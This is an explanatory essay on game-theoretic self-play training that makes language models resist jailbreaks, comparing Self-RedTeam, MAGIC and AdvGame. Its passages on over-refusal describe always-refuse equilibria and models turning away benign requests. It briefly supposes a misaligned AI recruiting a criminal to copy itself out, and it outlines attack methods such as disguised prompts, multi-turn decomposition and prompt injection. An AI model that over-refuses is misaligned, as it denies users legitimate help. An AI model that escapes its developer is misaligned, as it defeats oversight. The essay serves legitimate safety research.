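# When a zero-sum game is the wrong model of AI misuse

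## The zero-sum model and its six assumptions

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In two-player poker, for example, every chip one player wins comes from the other. Some methods for making AI systems safe assume this kind of contest. A company that provides a language model to the public (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) wants the model to help with ordinary work but refuse, for instance, to help someone make a poison. Some people will try to get that help anyway. Misuse here means a user getting a model's help for harm that the provider wants to prevent.

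Developers can prepare for misuse through self-play, a form of training in which models play attacker and defender. The attacker writes requests meant to draw out a harmful answer, the defender replies, and each learns from the score it gets. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on a zero-sum game between the two. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes self-play between one attacker and a collection of defenders.

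The people who misuse a deployed model may differ from that attacker. They want different things, they spend time and money, and many users share some of the provider's interests. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) drops the zero-sum assumption for a related reason. It describes the attacker and defender as having "distinct, not perfectly opposed objectives". To judge who is right, we need to know what the zero-sum model assumes, and that requires a little game theory.

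### A guard and two doors

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for that player. John Nash set out these definitions in the form still used today in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

Suppose a guard can cover only one of a building's two doors. An intruder picks a door without seeing which one is guarded. If he picks the unguarded door, he gets in, so the guard loses 1 and the intruder gains 1. If he picks the guarded door, nothing happens. The table lists the guard's payoff first.

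| | Intruder picks left | Intruder picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Guard covers left | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Guard covers right | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. A predictable player can be exploited. For example, a guard who always covers the left door loses 1 every night to an intruder who has noticed. Both players do better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities.

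Suppose the guard covers the left door with probability p. An intruder who goes left then gets in with probability 1 − p, and one who goes right gets in with probability p. If she assumes that he will find the better door, her expected loss is the larger of p and 1 − p. That is smallest at p = 1/2, where she loses 1/2 a night on average. Covering each door half the time is her minimax strategy, because it minimizes her largest expected loss. By the same reasoning, an intruder who picks each door half the time guarantees himself an expected gain of 1/2, whatever she does.

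Her ceiling and his floor are the same number. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are always equal in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, provided the players may randomise. Game theorists call this number the value of the game. Here it is 1/2 to the intruder.

The pair of 50/50 strategies is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. If either player chooses evenly between the doors, he gains 1/2 on average and she loses 1/2, whatever the other does. Nash introduced the idea for games of every kind, and pointed out that in two-player zero-sum games the equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies that the older theory had already called good. So in a zero-sum game, a player who only wants to limit the damage ends up with the same plan as one who expects a clever opponent and plays the best reply. This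 makes the model attractive for safety work, because a defender who finds the equilibrium also finds a limit on the damage any attacker can do to her.

### Charging for the attempt

In a modified version of the game, each attempt lowers the intruder's payoff by 0.6, for example because he needs tools or risks arrest, and he can choose to stay at home.

| | Intruder picks left | Intruder picks right | Intruder stays away |
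|---|---|---|---|
| Guard covers left | 0, −0.6 | −1, +0.4 | 0, 0 |
| Guard covers right | −1, +0.4 | 0, −0.6 | 0, 0 |

If the guard splits her time evenly, an attempt still gains the attacker 0.5 on average, but it costs him 0.6, so he does better not to try. The guard then loses nothing, even though the doors are no stronger and half of all attempts would still succeed. Making an attack not worth its cost to the attacker is called deterrence.

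The game is also no longer zero-sum, because the intruder can now stay away. The fee alone would not have had this effect. In the first two columns the payoffs add up to −0.6 in every cell, and as the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2016) notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, a game whose payoffs always add up to the same constant is in effect a zero-sum game. An intruder who had to attack every night would therefore choose between the doors as before. In the column where he stays away, however, the payoffs add up to 0. Both players prefer this outcome to a night of choosing doors at random, since she gets 0 instead of −0.5 and he gets 0 instead of −0.1.

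In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not cancel out. When their interests partly conflict and partly agree, as they do here, the interaction is called mixed-motive. The guard wants the doors safe and the intruder wants them open, but neither wants the intruder to come and fail.

The guard has room for error in this version. An attempt is worth the fee only if the attacker has a better than 60 percent chance of finding his door open, so any split between 40/60 and 60/40 makes attempts unprofitable. In the original game, the attacker could exploit any departure from an even split.

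A guard who didn't know about the fee and kept treating the game as zero-sum would still do well, because she would split her time evenly and nobody would come. But she would wrongly expect to lose 1/2 each night.

### Who moves first

So far, the two players have chosen without seeing each other's choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* separates such static games from dynamic ones, where the players act in a fixed order. In a Stackelberg game, a dynamic game that is important in security, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it before choosing. The commitment has to be binding, because a follower who expects the leader to back out will ignore it.

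In the free-entry version of the door game, committing makes no difference if the guard commits to the right strategy. If she announces "left door, every night", she loses every night. If she announces that she will toss a fair coin each evening, the intruder learns nothing useful, and her expected loss is still 1/2. Conitzer explains that in every two-player zero-sum game, the best commitment to a mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts. In general-sum games it can help, and it never hurts if the follower settles ties in the leader's favour.

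One more change to the example shows the difference. The intruder still pays a fee of 0.6, but the guard now pays 0.1 for each night on duty and may go home instead. If the two choose simultaneously, there is no equilibrium in which the intruder always stays away, because the guard would then go home to save the 0.1, and he would come. In the only equilibrium, she covers each door with probability 0.4 and otherwise goes home, while he tries each door with probability 0.1. Her expected loss is 0.2 a night, 0.08 from guarding and 0.12 from burglary. If she can instead publicly commit to covering each door with probability slightly above 0.4, he never comes, and she loses only about 0.08. She guards barely more often than before, so the gain comes from his knowing that she will keep to her commitment.

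A provider that releases a model is in roughly the leader's position, since attackers can study the model before deciding what to try. Researchers who plan patrols for airports and ports use a family of leader-follower models called Stackelberg security games, in which a defender spreads limited protection over targets and an attacker picks one. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), these games are generally not zero-sum.

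### Harm with and without an attacker

One should check that there is an attacker before asking whether the zero-sum model describes that attacker realistically. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the harms that AI may cause by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, that actor is the user, for example a hacker who wants help with an attack on critical infrastructure. The two players are then the user, who seeks harmful help from the AI model, and the provider, who controls access to it.

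Prompt injection resembles misuse, but the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material that a model reads, to turn the model against its user. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the person's email. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the attacker is neither the user nor the AI, and likens the technique to social engineering, in which con artists trick people into giving them access. Here the user is the victim and is on the same side as the provider. An argument that users and providers share interests therefore weakens the zero-sum model of misuse but not the zero-sum model of prompt injection.

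Plenty of harm involves no attacker. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. Nobody wanted the outage or gained from it, so there is no second player whose gain equals the first player's loss. They call such cases mistakes, and expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against them as it does against human error. They also distinguish structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. *International AI safety report 2026*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the international report of that name, distinguishes malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk in much the same way.

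Another category in the DeepMind scheme is misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. This category does have an adversary, the model itself, but we can learn little about it from the costs and motives of human users. The categories can also overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers.

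### Training, measuring and describing

People use the zero-sum model for at least three purposes: to train a defender, to measure the worst that could happen, and to describe the threat that a deployed system actually faces. The model can work well for one of these purposes and badly for another.

In training, the attacker works like a sparring partner. It can be useful without closely resembling real attackers, as long as training against it improves the model. The relevant evidence for this use is therefore evidence about the trained model.

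An unrealistic attacker can even be useful for measurement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing machine-learning systems against inputs designed to fool them, lists defence against real attackers and worst-case testing as separate reasons for doing such work. Part of its argument for worst-case testing is that random trials can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million has just under a 0.1 percent chance of seeing the failure. An adversary who searches for it may find it quickly, and if a strong adversary searches hard and finds nothing, that is good evidence that the failure won't happen by chance either. For misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in far more effort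 than a test team can.

Describing real attacks demands more of the model than testing a system does, because the model must be right about who attacks, what they want and what they are prepared to spend. Carlini and colleagues give an example of a threat that works better as a test than as a description. Researchers often study an attacker who alters road signs so that self-driving cars misread them. Real criminals may have little financial reason to do this, but it is still worrying if a car misreads a slightly altered sign.

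They defend the field's standard test for image classifiers in a similar way. That test lets the attacker change an image only very slightly, and they grant that it is highly limited and does not match real threats. But a system that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A false model like this can therefore be very useful, as long as testers don't take a pass as proof that a system is safe.

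The guard who ignored the fee is in the same position. Her even split was a good plan and 1/2 was a true ceiling on her expected losses, even though her description of the game was wrong. This defence has limits. If the scoring in training counts a chemist's ordinary question as an attack, the model will learn to turn chemists away, even if the attacker was used only for training. A ceiling on losses is also a poor guide to how much protection to buy when the likely losses are far below it.

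### The six assumptions

In the usual zero-sum game for a language model, an attacker sends a prompt, a defender replies, and a judge model scores the exchange as safe or unsafe. The attacker wants the score as low as possible and the defender wants it as high as possible. Of the six assumptions in this setup, only exactly opposed payoffs are part of the definition of "zero-sum". The other five come from how people normally build the game, and a modeller could relax several of them while keeping the payoffs opposed.

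1. There is one attacker. The guard faces a single intruder with a single aim and a fixed level of skill. A provider faces several attacker types, classes that differ in aim, skill and budget, and what stops a bored teenager may not slow down a professional.

2. The payoffs are exactly opposed. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. This fails as soon as there are two outcomes that both sides would rank the same way, for instance if a user would be happier with a safe and useful answer than with a refusal, and the provider would be happier to give one.

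3. Attacks are free. The intruder always tries a door, because a failed attempt leaves him no worse off than staying in bed.

4. The request shows whether it is harmful. In the door game anyone who tries a handle is an intruder. Let tenants use the same doors and the guard has a different job. A dual-use request is one whose answer serves both harmless and harmful purposes and whose text does not show which is meant: a question about how a certain computer virus spreads may come from someone writing the cure or someone writing the next virus.

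5. Both sides adapt until neither gains by changing. The comforting results of zero-sum theory hold at equilibrium. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, which leaves open whether any actual pair of players, or any actual training run, will arrive there.

6. A single exchange is the whole game. The intruder tries one door, once, and everyone goes home. Nobody remembers his face or changes the locks, and he does not come back the next night with what he learned. In the same way, the model has no place for a user who asks ten innocent-looking questions and puts the answers together, or for a provider who notices and closes the account.

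## What zero-sum self-play guarantees

A self-play game with one attacker, one defender and a judge can come with a mathematical guarantee that the defender will answer every prompt safely if the players reach equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove this for their training method, Self-RedTeam. The exact guarantee depends on how the game awards points.

### A round of Self-RedTeam

A single language model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. Every round starts from a seed prompt, which is a short, plainly worded request. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful requests, such as one for a program that deletes government files. The rest are harmless requests that look similar, such as one for a program that reads public government files.

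Half of the harmful seed prompts and half of the benign ones go straight to the defender, and the attacker rewrites the rest. It must make harmful requests harder to recognise while keeping their malicious aim, and make benign requests look suspicious while keeping them harmless. The defender therefore gets equal numbers of plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain benign and suspicious-looking benign prompts.

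Both roles can reason privately before they write, and the defender sees only the finished prompt. After the defender replies, a judge model called WildGuard decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

The score depends on these three labels. The defender earns h points for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It earns another f points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses f for the reverse. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

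| Prompt | Reply | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f | −h − f |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | h − f | f − h |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f | h + f |
| Benign | Harmless answer | h + f | −h − f |
| Benign | Refusal | h − f | f − h |
| Benign | Harmful answer | f − h | h − f |

The attacker can win points by provoking a needless refusal or by extracting something harmful. Liu and colleagues include benign prompts because, if all the prompts were harmful, the defender could get full marks by refusing everything.

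The attacker earns a further reward if the rewritten prompt matches its seed in being harmful or benign, and both roles earn one for following the required format. Reinforcement learning then makes the model's high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the main version of the method, the model also trains on 30,000 examples of ordinary, helpful replies, because the game alone made its conversation worse.

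### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 uses a simpler score for the defender, a single number between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. A bare refusal scores 0 on every prompt because it is safe but unhelpful. Each player's policy is its rule for choosing prompts or replies. According to the theorem, if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe.

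The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender's equilibrium policy gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker who sent that prompt every time would bring the defender's average score down to −1.
3. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by changing, so the defender's average must already be −1, the lowest score there is.
4. The defender could refuse everything instead and average at least 0. It would gain by changing, so the two policies were not an equilibrium after all.

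This argument holds only if the attacker wants whatever hurts the defender most. An attacker who only wanted help with fraud would have no reason to switch to a prompt that yields bomb-making instructions, so the defender could still give that unsafe reply at equilibrium.

The theorem also assumes that the players reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say they do not prove that training will reach one, and that an exact equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice. Natasha Jaques, one of the paper's authors, states the same condition in the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025). Jaques describes the game as at least "pointing us in the right direction" towards a provably safe model.

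The judge also has to be right, since "safe" here only means that the judge scores the reply as safe. If WildGuard misses some kind of harm, a defender that produces it freely can still satisfy the theorem. Liu and colleagues checked whether their models had only learned to get good scores from WildGuard. A model trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, did better on 8 of 11 measures than one trained with WildGuard, even when WildGuard was the judge in testing. The gains also held under several other judges and on tests with fixed labels. They therefore probably don't come from the quirks of one judge, though the judges may all miss some of the same harms.

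Finally, the proof assumes that the defender can always refuse and will score 0 for it. Any refusal score above −1 would also work, but the defender must be free to refuse every request, and the training game penalises blanket refusal.

### A defender that may not refuse

Under the training rewards, a refusal earns h + f on a harmful prompt and h − f on a benign one, so it does not always score 0. In an appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues connect the theory to the training by treating the extra demands as limits on each player's policies. The attacker must remain capable of producing benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse benign requests. The payoff within those limits is still zero-sum, so they conclude that the guarantee "applies verbatim". Training cannot enforce the limits exactly, so it uses penalties instead. Liu and colleagues argue that large enough penalties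 will bring the result close to the equilibrium of the game with strict limits.

But the last step of the proof uses a defender that refuses everything, which breaks the rule against refusing benign requests. Without that defender, there is no contradiction. The theorem may still be true of the restricted game, but it needs another proof.

The following argument is not in the paper. Suppose that every prompt is either harmful or benign, but never both, and that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some harmful prompt. The attacker can't send that prompt every time, because it has to turn benign seeds into benign prompts, but it can send it whenever it gets a harmful seed and otherwise play as before. At equilibrium this change can't help the attacker, so the defender's average over the harmful seeds must already be −1. Every prompt that the attacker makes from a harmful seed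 must therefore be getting an unsafe reply.

Suppose the defender keeps its policy but refuses those particular prompts. Its average over the harmful seeds rises from −1 to 0, and its replies to benign prompts stay the same. The defender has gained from the change, so it was not at equilibrium before. The same reasoning applies to an unsafe reply to a benign prompt, as long as the defender has a harmless answer to give instead.

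This repair fails if the same text can be both harmful and benign. Suppose a nurse and a poisoner ask the same question, in identical words, about which common medicines are deadly in combination, and any useful answer would help them both. The defender sees only the text, so if it may not refuse the nurse, it may not refuse the poisoner either. The change that repaired the proof is then no longer allowed, and the harmful answer can persist at equilibrium.

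Many dual-use requests are like this. Self-RedTeam's training doesn't reveal the problem because WildGuard assigns one label to each prompt's text. When the nurse and the poisoner ask the same question, they get the same label, which will be wrong for one of them.

### Refusing everything at equilibrium

A safe defender may still be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the game in Theorem 1 has equilibria in which the defender refuses every request.

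If an attacker sends only malicious prompts, on which no safe reply scores above 0, a defender that refuses everything scores 0 and can't do better. The attacker can't do better either, because a refusal scores 0 whatever the prompt, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. La Malfa and colleagues state this result for attackers whose policies stay close to a starting policy that concentrates on such prompts.

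An ideal defender would refuse the malicious prompts and give the best possible answer to everything else. It would also score 0 against this attacker and be at equilibrium. The public would find the two defenders very different, but the attacker never sends the ordinary requests that would reveal the difference. Reaching an equilibrium of this game is therefore not evidence that a model is useful.

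Unlike the payoff in the theorem, the rewards that Self-RedTeam uses in training rule out the always-refuse equilibrium, provided that the judge labels every prompt correctly and we ignore the side rewards for format and faithful rewriting. None of the papers makes the following argument. The defender can earn the top score of h + f on any prompt, by refusing if the prompt is harmful and giving a harmless answer if it is benign. A defender that always did this would average h + f, so at equilibrium the defender must average that much too. If its policy scored less on even one prompt, the attacker would gain by sending that prompt, so at equilibrium the defender refuses every harmful prompt and answers every benign one.

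That guarantee is stronger than Theorem 1's, and the penalty for needless refusals makes it possible. Like the repaired proof, the guarantee requires each text to have one correct label.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another zero-sum self-play game, which scores refusals differently. One model plays both attacker and defender, and a judge grades replies from 1 to 5, giving the safest grade to a refusal or a safe redirection. If only this grade counts, no reply scores higher than a refusal, so always refusing is an equilibrium strategy for the defender.

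### A guarantee for every reply

The proof of Theorem 1 treats the defender's reply to a given prompt as fixed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different replies. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that for such a defender the theorem guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0.

At a Nash equilibrium, the defender may still occasionally give a dangerous answer to a harmless question if its average score on that question is high enough. Suppose that, when asked about cleaning products, it gives a good answer, worth 1, nine times out of ten, and otherwise recommends a mixture that gives off poisonous gas, worth −1. Its average is 0.8. An attacker who sends only malicious prompts, and holds the defender to 0, would lose by switching to this question. The defender gains nothing by fixing its answer,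 because the question never comes up. Such a flaw can't survive on a malicious prompt, where no reply scores above 0, because even a rare unsafe reply would pull the average below 0 and the attacker would gain by sending that prompt.

Wen and colleagues use a stricter concept from the theory of sequential games, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to have a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Their proof has two steps. First, a refusal scores at least 0 on every prompt, so the best achievable average on any prompt is at least 0. Second, a defender that achieves the best average never gives a reply that scores below the best, since that would lower the average. Every reply it might give therefore scores at least 0 and is safe.

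The guarantee in this proof comes entirely from requiring the defender to be perfect on every prompt. The proof does not involve the attacker, so the guarantee would hold even if the game were not zero-sum, for example if the attacker wanted something unrelated to the defender's losses.

Training can't provide this guarantee because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models. They approximate it by training the attacker and defender in turns, holding one fixed while the other learns. In practice, the defender learns only from the prompts that the attacker happens to produce.

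Their rewards also treat ambiguous text differently. As written, their formula bases the reward for refusing or answering on the seed, whereas Self-RedTeam bases it on the rewritten prompt. Under the seed-based formula, if the attacker rewrote a harmful seed and a benign seed into the same text, the defender would earn points for refusing it in one round and lose points for refusing it in another.

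### How the trained models behave

Liu and colleagues trained five models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of that Llama model without most of its safety training. They tested the models on 14 safety evaluations, 11 with fixed prompts and three with attack methods that adapt to the model. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that get a harmful response. They also measured over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a request it should have answered.

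The best-known result is a cut in attack success of up to 95 percent. The ordinary Llama model showed a cut of that size on plain harmful prompts, from 6.3 to 0.3 percent. Disguised harmful prompts still succeeded much more often. The table gives results before and after training, in percent, for disguised harmful prompts, benign prompts with suspicious wording, and the plainer benign prompts of a test called XSTest.

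| Model | Disguised attacks that succeed | Suspicious-looking benign prompts answered | XSTest benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 87.2 → 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 95.6 → 96.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 92.4 → 94.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 98.8 → 92.0 |

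These are large improvements, but the models are still far from the theorem's equilibrium, where every figure in the first column would be zero. During training, the share of rounds in which the defender replied harmlessly settled near 100 percent. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training was approaching the safe region the theory predicts. But other people's disguised prompts still succeed so often that the defender may only have learned to handle its own attacker.

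Attacks spread over several messages fared even better. One of the adaptive methods, X-Teaming, breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking questions spread over three turns. Its success rate against the 7B Qwen model fell only from 88 to 80 percent.

To see how much of the improvement comes from the game, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of attacks. On the 14B Qwen model, disguised prompts succeeded 50.5 percent of the time after this training and 37.2 percent after self-play. On the 7B model the gap was smaller, 56.6 versus 48.9 percent, and on two other sets of disguised prompts the methods performed about equally well.

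Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8 percent more diverse, by a measure of similarity in meaning, than those of an attacker that trained alone against a fixed defender. When GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each by tactic, 86 percent of the lone attacker's attacks wrapped the request in a detailed story. No tactic accounted for more than 30 percent of the self-play attacks. Wen and colleagues object that diverse attacks are not necessarily effective.

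On benign requests, the four models that already had safety training answered slightly fewer of the suspicious-looking prompts and slightly more of the XSTest ones. Jaques puts the rise in refusals at 5 percent. The model without safety training went from answering nearly all of the suspicious-looking prompts to refusing about a fifth of them.

The refusal reward does not fully explain this result. When the ordinary Llama model played the game without private reasoning or the extra training on helpful replies, it answered only 52.8 percent of the suspicious-looking benign prompts. Private reasoning raised this to 85.2 percent and the extra training to 93.6 percent. The game penalised needless refusals in all three versions.

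Two other groups retested the Qwen models and found that XSTest scores fell slightly, whereas the original paper reports small rises. Wen and colleagues measured a drop from 94.0 to 90.4 percent for the 7B model, and La Malfa and colleagues measured a drop from 91.2 to 88.8 percent. The test has 250 benign prompts, so these drops amount to nine and six prompts. The effect on ordinary requests is probably small, and its direction is uncertain.

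Wen and colleagues report much lower attack success for their own method, MAGIC. On the 7B Qwen model, disguised prompts succeeded 70.1 percent of the time before training, 44.2 percent after Self-RedTeam and 19.8 percent after MAGIC. Qwen3Guard judged these tests and had also trained MAGIC's defender. With GPT-4o as the judge, MAGIC still did better, but the strongest adaptive attack they tried on the Qwen model succeeded 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 66.9 percent for Self-RedTeam. X-Teaming still obtained a harmful answer for 85.4 percent of the harmful requests.

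In one comparison, they froze the attacker and trained only the defender. Disguised prompts then succeeded 12.7 percent of the time, less often than with the full method. But the model answered only 81.2 percent of the benign XSTest prompts, compared with 94.5 percent under the full method. In that test, letting the attacker learn reduced needless refusals but made the defender slightly easier to attack.

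### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender share all their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so training one can also change the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this sharing weakens the attacker.

La Malfa and colleagues base their argument on what training does after each round. If the defender resists an attack, the update makes its safe reply more likely and the failed attack less likely. If the attack works, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. Two separate models would each get better at their own task. With shared parameters, the two updates conflict, and the researchers believe the model settles into "self-consistency", where it mostly produces attacks it can already resist.

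They back this up with a calculation. If training moves the shared parameters a small step η in the direction that most improves the defender's score, the attacker's score changes by roughly η times the inner product of the two players' gradients. A player's gradient is the direction in which its score rises fastest. So an update for one role affects the other. But in a zero-sum game, anything that raises the defender's score lowers the attacker's, whether or not the players share parameters. The calculation therefore can't show that sharing is to blame, or how much harm it does. A large enough model might also learn to behave quite differently under its two sets of instructions.

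There is some direct evidence of interference. Liu and colleagues found that the Llama attacker refused to write an attack in about 25 percent of 4,527 sampled cases, as if the model's safety training had carried over into the attacking role. The rate for the Qwen models was about 0.1 percent or less. They attribute the difference to Llama's general tendency to refuse too much. They also note that the attacker serves only to improve the defender, and that the Llama defender improved anyway.

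La Malfa and colleagues separate the roles by freezing the original model and training two small sets of additional parameters, one for the attacker and one for the defender. They call this Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. Its attackers were stronger than Self-RedTeam's. Against the original 7B Qwen model, they succeeded on 24 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 9 for Self-RedTeam. When each method's 7B attacker faced the other's defender, the Anchored Bipolicy attacker succeeded 18 percent of the time and the Self-RedTeam attacker 6 percent.

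It is hard to say how much of this comes from the separation itself. The new method also trains far fewer parameters, and its 7B attacker writes prompts almost three times as long, which may make the attacks more successful. Training sometimes broke down and left the model producing nonsense, such as long strings of exclamation marks. La Malfa and colleagues also credit the method with fewer needless refusals, but they report two figures for their 7B model on the same XSTest prompts, 88.4 and 91.5 percent, one below and one above the original model's 91.2 percent.

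Liu and colleagues used a single model partly to save memory, since two would need about twice as much. They also wanted to see whether a model could find and correct its own blind spots without adapting to the patterns of an outside attacker. Other projects, including MAGIC, *GPT-Red* and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use a separate attacker despite the extra memory.

Whether a stronger attacker leads to a safer defender seems to depend on model size. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, giving the attacker and defender separate parameters did better than Self-RedTeam on all seven measures of refusing harmful requests for the 3B model. Results were mixed for the 7B model, and Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven measures for the 14B model.

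## Interests that are only partly opposed

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's score is always the negative of the defender's. Two players can have exactly opposed interests even if their payoffs aren't negatives of each other, because tripling all of one player's payoffs, or adding 5 to each, wouldn't change that player's choices. Interests are exactly opposed if there are constants a and b, with b positive, such that the attacker's payoff is a − b × (the defender's payoff) in every outcome.

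No such constants exist if both sides rank even one pair of outcomes the same way, and there may be none even when the two rankings are exactly reversed. Suppose a model can refuse a harmful request, answer it in full, or give a partial answer that is almost useless to the attacker but embarrasses the provider.

| Outcome | Attacker's payoff | Provider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
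| Half-answer | 1 | −9 |
| Full answer | 10 | −10 |

The attacker likes the full answer best and the refusal least, and the provider's ranking is the reverse. But both would prefer a coin toss between a refusal and a full answer to the half-answer. The coin toss is worth 5 to the attacker and −5 to the provider on average. No choice of a and b fits this table, so the game is general-sum.

### When gibberish counts as a win

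*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that training games should not be zero-sum either. In its method, AdvGame, an attacker rewrites harmful and benign seed prompts and a defender answers them, much as in Self-RedTeam. The defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones, offering safe information on a related subject instead of just refusing.

In a sample of the judge's instructions, an excellent deflection of a harmful seed earns 8 to 10 points, a plain refusal 3 to 5, and a direct answer 0 to 2. Unreadable text also earns 0 to 2.

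If the attacker's reward were the negative of this score, the attacker would earn as much for making the defender produce gibberish as for extracting bomb-making instructions. AdvGame argues that this would make the attacker's task too easy, so training would end far from the equilibrium and the defender would not be robust.

Their solution is to swap the rewards. The defender earns its reward for deflecting a harmful seed or complying with a benign one, and the attacker earns its reward when the defender does the opposite. The attacker therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The table uses round numbers to show the difference for a harmful seed.

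| Reply | Defender | Attacker, negated reward | Attacker, swapped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With swapped rewards, gibberish is worthless to both players. Each would prefer a coin toss between a full answer and a good deflection.

The objection applies less clearly to Self-RedTeam itself. Its judge only labels a reply as harmful or harmless and as a refusal or not, so gibberish would presumably count as harmless and not a refusal. On a benign prompt, gibberish earns the defender the maximum reward, so the attacker has no reason to provoke it. On a harmful prompt, gibberish earns the attacker f − h, which is more than the −h − f it gets for a refusal but less than the h + f it gets for a harmful answer, so the attacker still has a reason to seek a harmful answer.

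The attacker's reward may also matter less than the dispute suggests. In the AdvGame researchers' idealised game, as in Wen and colleagues' proof, the defender has a best reply to each prompt regardless of the attacker's reward. (The analysis lets the defender's reply depend on the original seed, which a real defender can't see.) The choice between negated and swapped rewards therefore mostly determines which prompts the defender trains on, and only experiments can show which prompts train it better.

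### AdvGame and Self-RedTeam compared

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several other ways. It trains the attacker and defender as separate models because its developers argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Its judge compares two replies and picks the better one, which language models do more reliably than scoring a single reply. AdvGame generates its training prompts and replies with a moving average of recent versions of each model, which smooths out sudden changes.

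The researchers tested the main version of AdvGame on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the Self-RedTeam model released by Liu and colleagues for Qwen and trained their own Self-RedTeam model for Llama with the published code. Each cell lists results for the original model, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, in that order. The first five rows show attack success rates in percent. PAIR and GCG adapt their attacks to the model, and the other three tests use fixed prompts.

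| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, disguised attacks | 31.6 / 16.8 / 4.7 | 25.0 / 14.9 / 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6 / 41.1 / 8.5 | 58.6 / 11.5 / 6.4 |
| Do Anything Now attacks | 36.3 / 36.3 / 10.3 | 49.3 / 32.3 / 42.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 / 37.2 / 7.2 | 42.5 / 23.7 / 9.1 |
| GCG | 61.6 / 23.4 / 25.3 | 42.8 / 25.3 / 24.4 |
| WildJailbreak benign prompts answered (%) | 100.0 / 98.4 / 94.4 | 98.8 / 72.8 / 69.9 |
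| XSTest benign prompts answered (%) | 82.4 / 82.8 / 81.2 | 84.4 / 75.6 / 88.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 / 71.9 / 71.8 | 69.3 / 64.8 / 69.1 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 29.4 / 25.9 / 30.7 | 28.2 / 22.3 / 26.4 |
| Quality of ordinary answers (Arena-Hard) | 55.5 / 52.2 / 61.3 | 33.6 / 13.6 / 41.0 |

AdvGame does much better against most attacks and keeps the models more useful. It has little or no advantage against GCG, which adds unreadable strings of characters to a prompt. Its developers designed AdvGame for attacks in ordinary language. The Llama model also refuses almost a third of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, which the researchers attribute to a weak attacker that produced too few good examples of benign requests that look suspicious.

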